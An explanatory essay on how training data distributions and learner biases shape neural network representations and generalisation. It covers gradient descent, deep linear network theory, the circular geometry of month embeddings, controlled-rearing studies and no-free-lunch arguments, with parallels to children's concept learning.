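# How training data shapes what neural networks represent and how they generalise, with parallels in human learning

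## Data distributions, representations and generalisation

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers supply many examples rather than writing out the network's behaviour by hand, and an automatic procedure adjusts the connection strengths until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. How the network handles new inputs depends on those examples, the network's structure and the procedure. The data distribution is the frequency with which items, combinations and sequences occur in the training material. How far it determines what a network represents and how the network treats new cases is an open question in machine learning. Psychologists were already asking a version of this question, about how much of what children know comes from experience.

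### Training by gradient descent

The adjustable numbers in a network are weights, one per connection, and biases, one per unit. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and its bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Even the cartoon network in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) has 42 weights and 10 biases. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The procedure looks for weights that make the loss small on the training examples. This doesn't guarantee that the same weights will also work on new examples, and *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) describes that as a "hope".

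A network with a single weight w outputs w times its input. If the input is 2, the desired output is 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of the slope from w. With a fraction of 0.05, w goes to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the error to 5.76, and further steps bring w towards 3.

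A full-sized network does this for all its weights at once. Backpropagation computes the slopes using the chain rule from calculus. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, described the loss as a hilly landscape over the space of weight values, with each step taking the steepest way down. Most practitioners estimate the slope from a few examples at a time, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

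The data distribution enters this procedure directly. The loss is an average over the training examples, so one can write it as

L(w) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(w, x)

where p(x) is the share of the training data that item x makes up and ℓ(w, x) is the error on that item. Other things equal, an item with 10% of the data pulls on the weights a hundred times as hard as an item with 0.1%. Once the error on the common item is close to zero its pull fades, and the rare items begin to count for more. Frequency therefore affects when a network learns something, even where it ends up learning everything.

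### Representations

Each input to a neural network produces a pattern of activity across the units of each hidden layer between input and output. That pattern is the input's representation in that layer. No one specifies these patterns directly; they result from adjusting the weights to reduce a loss that depends only on the output. They affect how the network handles new cases because similar patterns have similar effects on later layers. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) gave the example of Tuesday and Thursday. If a network represents the two words by nearly the same pattern, much of what it has learned about one also applies to the other.

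A feature is a property computable from the input, such as the shape of an object in a picture. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives the example of whether a sentence contains the word "cake". Any input has many features, and a network represents some strongly and others weakly or not at all.

Researchers have traced the shape of at least one representation to counts in the data. Language models represent the twelve months of the year as points lying roughly on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur near each other in text, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so the figure for December and January is about the same as for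 June and July. They proved that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models, simple networks that learn one vector per word from pairwise co-occurrence alone. They have no such proof for large language models, but the shape they measured there matches the prediction. The circle also survived in embeddings of moderate size when they deleted every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use also varies with the time of year, which spreads the pattern over the whole vocabulary.

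### Generalising within and beyond the training distribution

Generalisation is how a learner responds to cases it was not trained on. The usual test is to train on part of the data and measure accuracy on the rest, which therefore comes from the same distribution. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that theorists have long concentrated on this situation and that it is unrealistic, since even the best systems tend to perform worse in the field than in the laboratory. Generalisation to cases from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution generalisation. In language, the new cases can differ from the training data in several ways. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) separates structural generalisation, to sentences more complex than any in training, from lexical generalisation, to a familiar construction with words that never appeared in that construction during training.

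Accuracy on held-back data may not show which rule a network has learned. If every triangle in the training pictures is red and every square is blue, a network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape will both score 100% on held-back pictures that follow the same pattern. Only a picture that breaks the pattern, such as a blue triangle, will distinguish them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation to another when the data fit both. If the designers wanted the network to use shape and it learned to use colour, then colour was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but fails when conditions change.

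Psychologists similarly distinguish rule-based generalisation, in which a learner classifies a new case by the few features that define the category, from exemplar-based generalisation, in which the learner classifies it by its overall similarity to remembered examples. For example, someone who sees a bat for the first time, having never seen any flying animal except birds, would decide it is not a bird if they applied the rule that birds have feathers, but would decide it is a bird if they relied on its resemblance to birds they remember.

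### Properties of a distribution

In most natural data, a few items are very common and most are rare. The standard description of this skew is the Zipf distribution, in which the item of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α. A larger α means more skew. Dividing 1/r^α by the sum of these values over all items gives each item's share of the data. For 1,000 items and α = 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.49, so the most common item makes up 1/7.49 of the data, or about 13%.

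| α | Commonest item | Ten commonest together | Rarest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | about 1 in 7,500 |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | about 1 in 1.6 million |

When the exponent α is 2, a training set of a million examples is more likely than not to lack the rarest item. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) noted in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of about 1.

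The diversity of examples is distinct from their frequency. A thousand copies of one photograph of a dog and single photographs of a thousand dogs give "dog" the same frequency, but only the second set shows what dogs have in common. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports an experiment in which models trained on more varied instances of a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", generalised it better.

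Features can also be correlated to different degrees. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, controlled this correlation in a set of generated pictures. They assigned each of ten shapes its own colour and chose the probability that a picture's colour would match its shape, from 0.1, which with ten colours means no correlation, up to 1. Features that point to the same answer can differ in predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the answer, and in availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. These two properties can vary independently. In another of their datasets, the hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the experimenters varied the predictivity of the easy one from useless to perfect.

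Burstiness is the tendency of an item to occur in clusters rather than evenly over time. The surname of a minor official may be absent from a newspaper for years and then appear twelve times in one article. Two bodies of text can contain each word the same number of times but differ greatly in burstiness. Lastly, training on the same examples in a different order, or curriculum, can lead to a different network, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights left by the previous steps.

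Several of these properties are relevant to the distinction between in-weights and in-context learning. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, as when a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". In-context learning means answering from examples in the current input, without changing the weights. For example, if a prompt pairs three invented words with their meanings and the model then uses one of them correctly, it has learned in context.

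### Measuring a representation

Linear probes are a common way to test what a network represents, but they can mislead. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained to predict a feature from a frozen network's activity on many inputs, then tested on new ones. High accuracy shows that the feature is easy to read from the activity, but not that training put it there. Hermann and Lampinen probed AlexNet, a standard image network, while its weights were still random. The probe identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. On pictures of large letters made up of small ones, it could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. An untrained network is therefore the right baseline for any claim about what training has added.

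Another method turns the regression round and predicts the activity from the feature. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − (variance left over after the prediction) / (total variance),

and it measures how much of the activity a feature accounts for. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on strings of 32 zeros and ones to report two features, an easy one (the value of a single position) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other positions is odd). The network became perfect at both on new strings. Yet the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, figures that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give in a later discussion of the result. The data distribution moved these shares too. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present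 in 50%, again with perfect accuracy on both. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it.

The network used the hard feature even though it accounted for little of the variance. Shifting the activity along that feature's direction could flip the network's answer for it while leaving the other answer unchanged. So a small share of variance can be all that a computation needs, and a large share is poor evidence that a feature is important.

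Representational similarity analysis compares whole systems by tabulating, for each one, how similar its activity patterns are for every pair of inputs, and then correlating the two tables. This works even between a network and a brain, because the size of the tables doesn't depend on the number of units or neurons. The method is also subject to the problem with variance. In the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues review, a network trained on both easy and hard features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy features and very unlike one trained only on the hard features, so high similarity may mean only that two systems share their easiest features.

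### Why controlled rearing supports causal claims

All three methods describe a trained network, but they do not identify which property of the data made it that way. Comparing trained networks does not settle this either, because models trained on different data usually also differ in size, architecture and length of training. Even when those are held equal, datasets that differ in one statistic tend to differ in others.

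*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that observational data can be badly misleading about how the number of times a symbol occurs in training affects how well a network learns it. The study used artificial languages generated by random automata, small machines that emit symbols as they move between states with fixed probabilities. When the experimenters controlled the sampling so that a chosen symbol occurred a set number of times in text from any given automaton, the network's error fell as the count rose. When each automaton generated text freely, error first rose with the count, peaking near 250 occurrences, which wrongly suggested that extra examples do harm. The two results differed because automata that naturally emit a symbol only a few times are easier to learn in general, which confounds the observational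 comparison.

In controlled rearing, researchers apply the same logic to a learner's entire training. They train one learner from scratch on data altered in one respect and compare it with an otherwise identical learner trained on the original data. The name recalls experiments in which biologists raise animals in controlled surroundings. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) explains that because the learners share an initial state and an objective and differ only in their input, any difference at the end must come from that input. In practice, initial weights are random, so researchers train several copies per condition. Studies of how children acquire language can only observe, because researchers may not withhold a grammatical construction from a child for years.

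The design can also hold the data fixed and vary the learner. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained two architectures on a language that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even. One was the LSTM, an older recurrent design that reads a sequence item by item. The other was the transformer, which relates all the items in its input to one another and underlies most current language models. With equal numbers of relevant examples, the transformer's error levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of that level.

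Most of this evidence comes from small networks, because retraining pretrained models with large corpora is "highly impractical", according to *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022). *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) reports that most such studies remove direct evidence for a usage and test whether the model arrives at it anyway, while few examine what stops a model from generalising too far. Null results need particular care. The circle of months survives the deletion of every sentence with two months in it, but Karkada and colleagues traced its survival to other statistics in the same text, so the result does not show that the data did not matter.

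### The experience view and the learner view

On the experience view, the training distribution is the main influence on what a network represents and how it generalises. If so, different learners with the same rich experience should turn out much alike, and copies of the same learner should differ if they are trained on different distributions.

According to the learner view, how a learner generalises depends mostly on built-in structure, the architecture or the learning procedure. If so, learners built differently should generalise differently from the same data, and a given learner should be unable to make some generalisations however its data are arranged.

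Researchers agree that both the data and the learner matter, but disagree about how much each contributes. Chan and colleagues, whose title attributes in-context learning in transformers to the data, also report that recurrent networks never acquired it from the same data. The relative contributions are hard to measure because they depend on what an experimenter chooses to vary. The data will explain nearly all the differences in results when a study trains one architecture on ten datasets, but the architecture will explain nearly all of them when a study trains ten architectures on one dataset.

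## The view that experience does most of the shaping

According to the experience view, a general-purpose learning procedure with almost no built-in knowledge of any particular subject will acquire categories, hierarchies and even maps because its training data has that structure. The argument began with a small model of how children acquire concepts. Its supporters have since worked out exactly which statistics produce which representations in some simple networks.

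### The connectionist account of concepts

Early computer models of human knowledge stored facts as explicit propositions. Quillian's 1969 hierarchy of living things recorded that a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, and attached each property to the level where it applied. Connectionists hold that knowledge consists instead in the strengths of many connections. In 1993 Rumelhart and Todd trained a network on the facts in Quillian's hierarchy to show how this could work. The network received an item and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and had to produce every true completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly" (Jones and McClelland, 2025, *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*). There were eight items, four relations and 36 possible completions.

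This network comes to treat robins and canaries alike because nearly everything true of one is true of the other, so the same weight changes reduce the error on both. It does this without any unit that stands for "bird". Rogers and McClelland built a general theory of human concepts on this idea in their book *Semantic Cognition* (2004). They emphasised that properties cluster in the world, so that things with feathers, for example, also tend to have wings and to fly. A network that learns gradually from many encounters picks up these clusters, and on their account categories consist of them. Their simulated network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one individual item from another.

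Critics replied in 2008 that real knowledge of meaning could not come solely from mechanisms that learn the statistics of data. Jones and McClelland also concede that Rumelhart and Todd built both the task and the network for the purpose. The network received "robin" and "fly" as ready-made units, whereas a child first has to pick out the robin from the scene.

### The direct-fit argument

In *Direct Fit to Nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) made a much bolder version of the claim that covers brains in general. Natural selection fits organisms to their surroundings without any model of why a trait works. Hasson and colleagues suggest that brains learn in the same way, by adjusting a huge number of connections until the predictions are good enough to act on. They write that artificial networks "do not learn simple, human-interpretable rules or representations of the world". Instead,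 the networks interpolate, which means they estimate new cases from the known cases that surround them.

A flexible curve drawn through thousands of temperature readings, for example, gives good estimates for the hours between readings, although it contains no physics. It is useless for predicting next year's temperatures. A learner like this will do well if its experience is dense enough that most new cases fall between old ones, and according to the direct-fit argument, rich natural experience is that dense. *Direct Fit to Nature* argues that the order researchers find inside trained networks is often "mistakenly interpreted in terms of elegant design principles", when it is a product of mindless optimisation on structured data.

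*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), which uses simulations to support direct fit, argues that with enough data, representations fitted by interpolating between images will come to approximate the objects and scenes that cause those images. This is its reply to the possible objection that interpolation could never give a learner representations of objects.

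The comparison with evolution complicates the experience view, because if evolution is also a fitting process, then whatever a newborn brain starts with was fitted to the experience of its ancestors. Direct fit therefore supports the idea that blind optimisation can do the shaping, but it doesn't establish how much of that optimisation happens within one lifetime, or which property of the data produces which representation. Answering the second question requires a model simple enough to solve.

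### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, obtained one by removing the nonlinear function from the units. Their network has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and its output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x identifies the item, W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. Such a network can't compute anything that a single matrix of weights couldn't. However, its learning is nonlinear, because the slope of the error for each matrix depends on the current values of the other.

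What drives the learning is the input–output correlation matrix C, the average of y·xᵀ over the training data, which records how strongly each property goes with each item. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, or mode, pairs a pattern over the items (v) with a pattern over the properties (u). For instance, v might be positive for animals and negative for plants, and u positive for "can move" and negative for "has roots". The singular value s measures how much of the data the mode accounts for.

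Suppose that the weights start out small and random, and that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another. The modes then grow independently. If a is the strength that a mode has reached in the network, it obeys

da/dt = (2/τ) · a · (s − a)

where the constant τ sets the unit of time. The solution, starting from a₀, is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

While a is tiny, (s − a) is almost equal to s, so a grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. Once a is close to s, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially at the same rate. A mode that starts at ε takes about (τ/2s)·ln(s/ε) to reach half its final value and as long again to come within ε of that value, for a total of about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε). Apart from the logarithm, this time is proportional to 1/s, so a mode twice as strong takes about half as long.

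The multiplying factor a comes from depth. The error signal that changes W₁ passes through W₂, so it is weak while W₂ is small, and growth in either matrix speeds up growth in the other. A network with only one layer of weights lacks this feedback, and every mode covers the same fraction of its distance in the same time.

### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

A slightly enlarged version of their own example shows the role of the data. A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

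To find the singular values, count shared properties. Every item has three properties, the two animals share two, the two plants share two, and an animal and a plant share one. The pattern that gives all four items the same sign has a squared singular value of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For the pattern that is positive for animals and negative for plants, it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. Contrasting the canary with the salmon gives 3 − 2 = 1, and so does contrasting the oak with the rose. (These are counts and not averages, which changes the unit of time but not the order of learning.)

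| Mode | Singular value | Half learned at | Singular value without "move" and "roots" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.5τ | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.2τ | 1 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.5τ | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.5τ | 1 |

The times are for modes that all start at 0.001. The network learns to tell animals from plants well before it can tell a canary from a salmon, although nobody gave it the words "animal" and "plant" and it sees all four items equally often.

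If we delete "move" and "roots" from the data, any two items share exactly one property, and the singular values become √5, 1, 1 and 1. The contrast between animals and plants is then no stronger than any other contrast. Although the learner is unchanged, the trained network now places all four items equally far apart and no longer groups them into animals and plants.

The deletion also changes how the network generalises. Suppose the trained network learns one new fact about the canary by changing only the connections from the hidden layer to a new output unit. Saxe and colleagues show that the network extends the fact to another item in proportion to how similar the two items' hidden patterns are. After training on the full data, the network extends the fact to the salmon at a strength of 0.37 and to the oak at 0.14. After training without "move" and "roots", the strength is 0.24 for both.

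A category can also be too faint to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K items that tend to share L features, hidden among N items and F features. Its members have the features with probability p, while everything else in the table has probability q. In large tables, whether the network finds the category depends on a single number, which they call coherence:

coherence = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) · KL/√(NF)

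The network can learn a category only if its coherence is above 1. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor in the formula is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, the network can then learn a category of 40 items and 40 features, which has a coherence of about 1.26, but not one of 30 items and 30 features, which has a coherence of about 0.71. The formula depends on how many things the category covers and how reliably their features go together, not on what the category means.

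### The comparison with children

Children generally make broad distinctions, such as between animate and inanimate things, before finer ones within each class. Psychologists call this progressive differentiation, and studies by Keil and by Mandler and her colleagues found it in the 1970s and 1990s. The linear theory reproduces this order whenever the data form a hierarchy, because broad distinctions affect more items and properties and so have larger singular values.

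The deep linear network also resembles children in two other ways. Young children sometimes believe things that no one could have taught them, such as that worms have bones. The network makes the same kind of mistake, although one would expect gradual learning from examples to bring each belief steadily closer to the truth. In the four-item example, its estimate that salmon can fly begins near zero, climbs to about 0.38 once the network has learned what living things and animals have in common, and drops back to zero as it learns to separate the salmon from the canary. The temporary error arises because training improves the predictions as a whole as fast as possible, even if one of them gets worse for a while. Young children also extend a new fact more widely than older children do, as the network does earlier in training. When it has half learned the first mode, a new fact about the canary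 would extend to the oak at a strength of about 0.77, compared with 0.14 at the end of training.

The theory fits naming less well. People learn and produce names most readily at a middle level, saying "bird" before "animal" or "robin", but for an ordinary hierarchy the theory always predicts an advantage for the broadest category. Saxe and colleagues point out that naming studies involve older children, so the two findings needn't conflict. They can also produce a middle-level advantage by making the categories at that level negatively similar to one another, but they don't show that the categories children meet have this property. People also often still learn the middle level first when experimenters control the frequency of names.

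A match in the order of learning is modest evidence about mechanism. It shows that children could develop in this order without innate categories. This supports the experience view, because the order had been one reason to posit such categories, but it doesn't show that children lack them.

### How far the linear theory extends

The theory describes linear networks, but real networks are not linear. Lampinen and colleagues' network perfectly learned the hard feature, which was whether the sum of four binary digits is odd. This feature has no correlation with any single digit, so its singular value is zero and a linear network would never learn it. The theory seems to be a good guide to the structure that simple correlations reveal, which networks often learn early, but no guide to the rest. Saxe and colleagues say that it barely scratches the surface of human semantic knowledge, and they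 list context and causal structure among the things it leaves out.

The prediction that different learners with the same experience will turn out much alike depends on the assumption of small initial weights. Saxe and colleagues found that two linear networks starting from different small weights ended up with nearly identical tables of similarities between items, even though their individual units behaved differently. Two networks that started from large weights learned the same answers but ended up with different tables. So shared experience produces shared representations only when the initial weights are small, and the engineer, rather than the data, sets their size.

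The learning procedure matters too. In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) used the same data throughout, eight living things with 15 properties, and varied the rule for changing the weights. They adjusted the amount of Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together whether or not the output is right, and the amount of feedback from the output to the hidden layer. Many of the rules brought the training error to zero, but only a group centred on gradient descent showed clear progressive differentiation and temporary false beliefs. With strong Hebbian learning, the hidden patterns did not reflect the hierarchy at all. Under one rule, a network that had learned a new property of the oak did not generalise it according to the hierarchy, even at the end of training.

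This seriously qualifies the view, because the hierarchy was in the data in every case, yet some learners mastered the task without representing it. Cao and colleagues add that they deliberately kept the hierarchy out of the inputs and put it only in the properties to be predicted. Hebbian learning might also find the hierarchy when the inputs contain it.

Jones and McClelland moved closer to current language models by turning the Rumelhart and Todd facts into 92 three-word sentences, such as "robin can fly", and training a minimal transformer to predict the last word. It learned in two phases. At first it used only the relation, so after "can" it predicted things that living things can do, whatever the item was. Later it began to use the item too. The first phase comes partly from the data, because the relation alone rules out most of the 36 completions. But the architecture probably affects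 the order as well, because the relation reaches the output through two weight matrices and the item through four.

They also compared the similarities among the eight items in this small model with those in ten pretrained language models, and found an average correlation of 0.73. That is striking for a model trained on only 92 sentences. Still, eight items make only 28 pairs, and any system that separates plants from animals would do fairly well on them.

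### Why the months form a circle

Besides hierarchies, Saxe and colleagues solved the case of items arranged in a ring, where neighbours tend to share properties, and found that the modes are sine and cosine waves around the ring. Karkada and colleagues found that the names of the months form this kind of ring in ordinary text.

Their theory concerns word-embedding models and starts from a score for each pair of words:

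M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(i) is the frequency of word i. The score is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Earlier work had shown that training a word-embedding model is approximately the same as finding the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these scores. An eigenvector is a set of values, one for each word, that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's position.

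Because the score for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is in effect the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and the eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are waves. To see why, write c(m) for the score of two months m apart and multiply the matrix by the pattern cos(2πk/12), where k is the number of the month. Because c(m) is the same forwards and backwards, the result is the same cosine multiplied by

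λ = Σ c(m) · cos(2πm/12)

with the sum running over all twelve intervals. The sine pattern has the same eigenvalue, so month k gets a pair of coordinates proportional to cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12). Those are twelve equally spaced points on a circle.

These waves come first because they have larger eigenvalues than faster waves. Suppose the score is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each further month of separation. The once-a-year wave then has an eigenvalue of about 1.98, the twice-a-year wave has one of about 0.98, and faster waves have even smaller ones. Only a constant pattern has a larger eigenvalue, 2.95, but it doesn't affect how the months are arranged because it is the same for every month. In Wikipedia the scores do fall off roughly exponentially, so the slow waves dominate and a plot of the two leading directions shows a circle.

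Historical years form a line rather than a ring, so the same method predicts an open, rippled curve, and Karkada and colleagues found one. The curve departs from the predicted shape with kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss events in those years. For the US states, where the relevant distance is geographical, the leading directions vary slowly across the map.

### Why the circle survives the deletion

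Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrence between months from the matrix by setting the score of every pair of months to zero, the value for words that appear together only by chance. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, the months still lay on a circle in the right order. This seems at first to count against the view that experience does most of the shaping, because if co-occurrence between months produces the circle, removing it should destroy the circle.

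Other seasonal words supply the missing information. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the months' order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, was not. In the mathematical model, the eigenvalues for the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion alters only 144 entries (12 × 12) however large the vocabulary is, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors hardly change.

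The circle's survival also depends on the learner's limited size. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the altered matrix in full, including the zeros, and the circle would disappear. Smaller embeddings have to discard such details and keep the strong, widely shared patterns in the data, including the seasonal one that produces the circle.

### From word embeddings to language models

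The theory fits imperfectly even for word-embedding models, which the proofs cover. Its simplest version assumes that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but the one from Wikipedia has about as many negative as positive eigenvalues. As a result, the theory gets the relative sizes of the waves right but usually not their absolute sizes.

Karkada and colleagues gave the large language model Gemma 2 2B, which has two billion parameters, short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its internal activity. The months formed a circle and the years a rippled curve, much as the theory predicted. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, produced more similar activity than the theory allows, because Gemma reads numbers digit by digit. This deviation came from the model's design rather than the text. In word embeddings, "May" is displaced by its second meaning.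 Language models can use context to correct for this, which word embeddings can't. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer in Gemma, and the theory doesn't explain this.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same approach to hierarchies. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, and found that the co-occurrence score falls as the number of steps between two words in the tree grows. They proved that, for a regular tree, the leading directions that divide the words separate the broadest branches, and weaker directions separate finer ones. Organisms split first into animals and plants, then animals split into birds and fish, and plants into flowers and trees. The network of Saxe and colleagues learns distinctions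 in a similar order over time, whereas here the order is by strength in a finished embedding. The same pattern appeared in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score candidate next words, far more clearly than when the words were shuffled.

Park and colleagues had proposed a rival explanation, that language models arrange concepts hierarchically because the arrangement is useful. It lets a model change "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal", which requires the direction that distinguishes birds from other animals to be at right angles to the direction for animals. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in embeddings that they computed from co-occurrence alone, where this usefulness had no influence. They conclude that the arrangement may be useful, but that its usefulness doesn't explain why it exists.

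That seems right for word embeddings but less certain for Gemma, because training a model to predict text favours any arrangement that improves its predictions. Both teams compared their predictions with a language model that was already trained. Neither retrained one on text with different co-occurrences to see whether the shapes changed accordingly, as controlled rearing would require.

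## The view that the learner's built-in biases do most of the shaping

Training data alone can't determine how a learner handles cases it hasn't seen, because functions that agree on every training example can disagree everywhere else. The learner's built-in biases must help determine which of these functions it learns. Supporters of the learner view think these biases mostly determine how it generalises, though they disagree about whether the biases come from knowledge of particular subjects or from a general preference for simple functions.

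### Underdetermination and the no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose a learner must answer 0 or 1 for every setting of four binary inputs. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible cases, and so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions. After the learner has seen the answers to 12 cases, each of the other four answers could still be 0 or 1, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the data. For example, if the answer equalled the first input in all 12 cases, and the case where all four inputs are 1 is still unseen, then "copy the first input" and "copy the first input unless all four inputs are 1" both fit. In an early machine learning paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Tom Mitchell argued that a learner therefore needs a bias, meaning some basis for choosing between functions that fit the data equally well.

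In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer proved a general version, one of several results known as no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible binary classification problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right, so a learner that always picks the most complicated function that fits the training data does as well as one that picks the simplest. In the four-input problem, whatever a learner answers for the four unseen cases, one of the 16 remaining functions matches all four answers, four functions match three, six match two, four match one and one matches none. The average is two out of four.

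This is compatible with learning from real data, and with using one learner for many problems, because the average gives every function equal weight and almost all functions have no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many real datasets well below the size that random labels would need. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a learner can be justified only relative to its assumptions. The theorems therefore establish that a successful learner must have a bias that suits its problems,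 but not what that bias is or where it came from.

The direct-fit argument also relies on a bias, because interpolation assumes that similar cases have similar answers. This assumption fails completely for parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, because changing any single input changes the answer. If the unseen cases all have an even number of 1s, their nearest neighbours all have an odd number, and a learner that copies those neighbours gets every unseen case wrong. Hasson and colleagues could plausibly reply that few properties in nature behave like parity, but they would then be conceding that interpolation has a bias and arguing that it suits the world.

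### Core knowledge and "start-up software"

Biases can be specific to particular subjects. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) gives the example of someone who points to a rabbit and says, "Look, there's a gavagai!" The word could mean the rabbit, its ear or its whiskers, but people favour meanings that cover the whole object. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that infants have core knowledge, a small number of early systems for reasoning about things such as objects and other agents.

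Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) apply findings of this kind to machines in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Infants expect objects to persist, to be solid and to hold together, and they discount physically implausible paths. They also understand that other people have goals and beliefs. Lake and colleagues call these abilities "start-up software" and argue that they explain much of the speed of later learning. A child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game can infer that the figure on the screen is seeking rewards and avoiding punishments, which immediately narrows down which objects are good and which are bad. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all this from the pixels and the score.

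"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" proposed giving machines intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and having them build causal models of the world instead of just recognising patterns. It deliberately left open whether infants' abilities in these areas are innate or learned early. Its argument requires only that children have them before they meet a new task. The paper offers good evidence that children don't approach a game as an untrained network does, but much weaker evidence that the difference is built in.

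The evidence of innate structure is more direct in biology. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, points out that genes encode a large part of the brain's connectivity and that some behaviour develops without prior exposure to the relevant stimuli. Evolution also limits what an animal can learn, so scientists who train animals have to adapt their tasks to what the species does in the wild. Yet he also cites human findings that point the other way. People are much worse at recognising upside-down faces, perhaps because they rarely see them. With enough training, people also become expert at recognising invented objects called Greebles from new viewpoints, and they do so using a brain area that normally responds strongly to faces. Even if that area is innately specialised for faces, training was able to extend its use to other objects.

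### The preference for simple functions

On the learner view, the built-in bias could be a general preference for simple functions rather than innate knowledge of any subject, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have this preference. They found that GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, was far more likely to generate number sequences with short descriptions than sequences with long ones. Language models with random weights showed the same preference even before training, so it doesn't depend on training text. The team also rearranged tables of numbers on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, to classify them. Although these tables have no spatial structure, the networks learned solutions compact enough to guarantee much of their accuracy on new rows.

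A built-in preference for simplicity supports the learner view but weakens the usual argument for specialised learners. If most real problems have simple structure, one flexible learner with a general bias towards simplicity could handle many of them.

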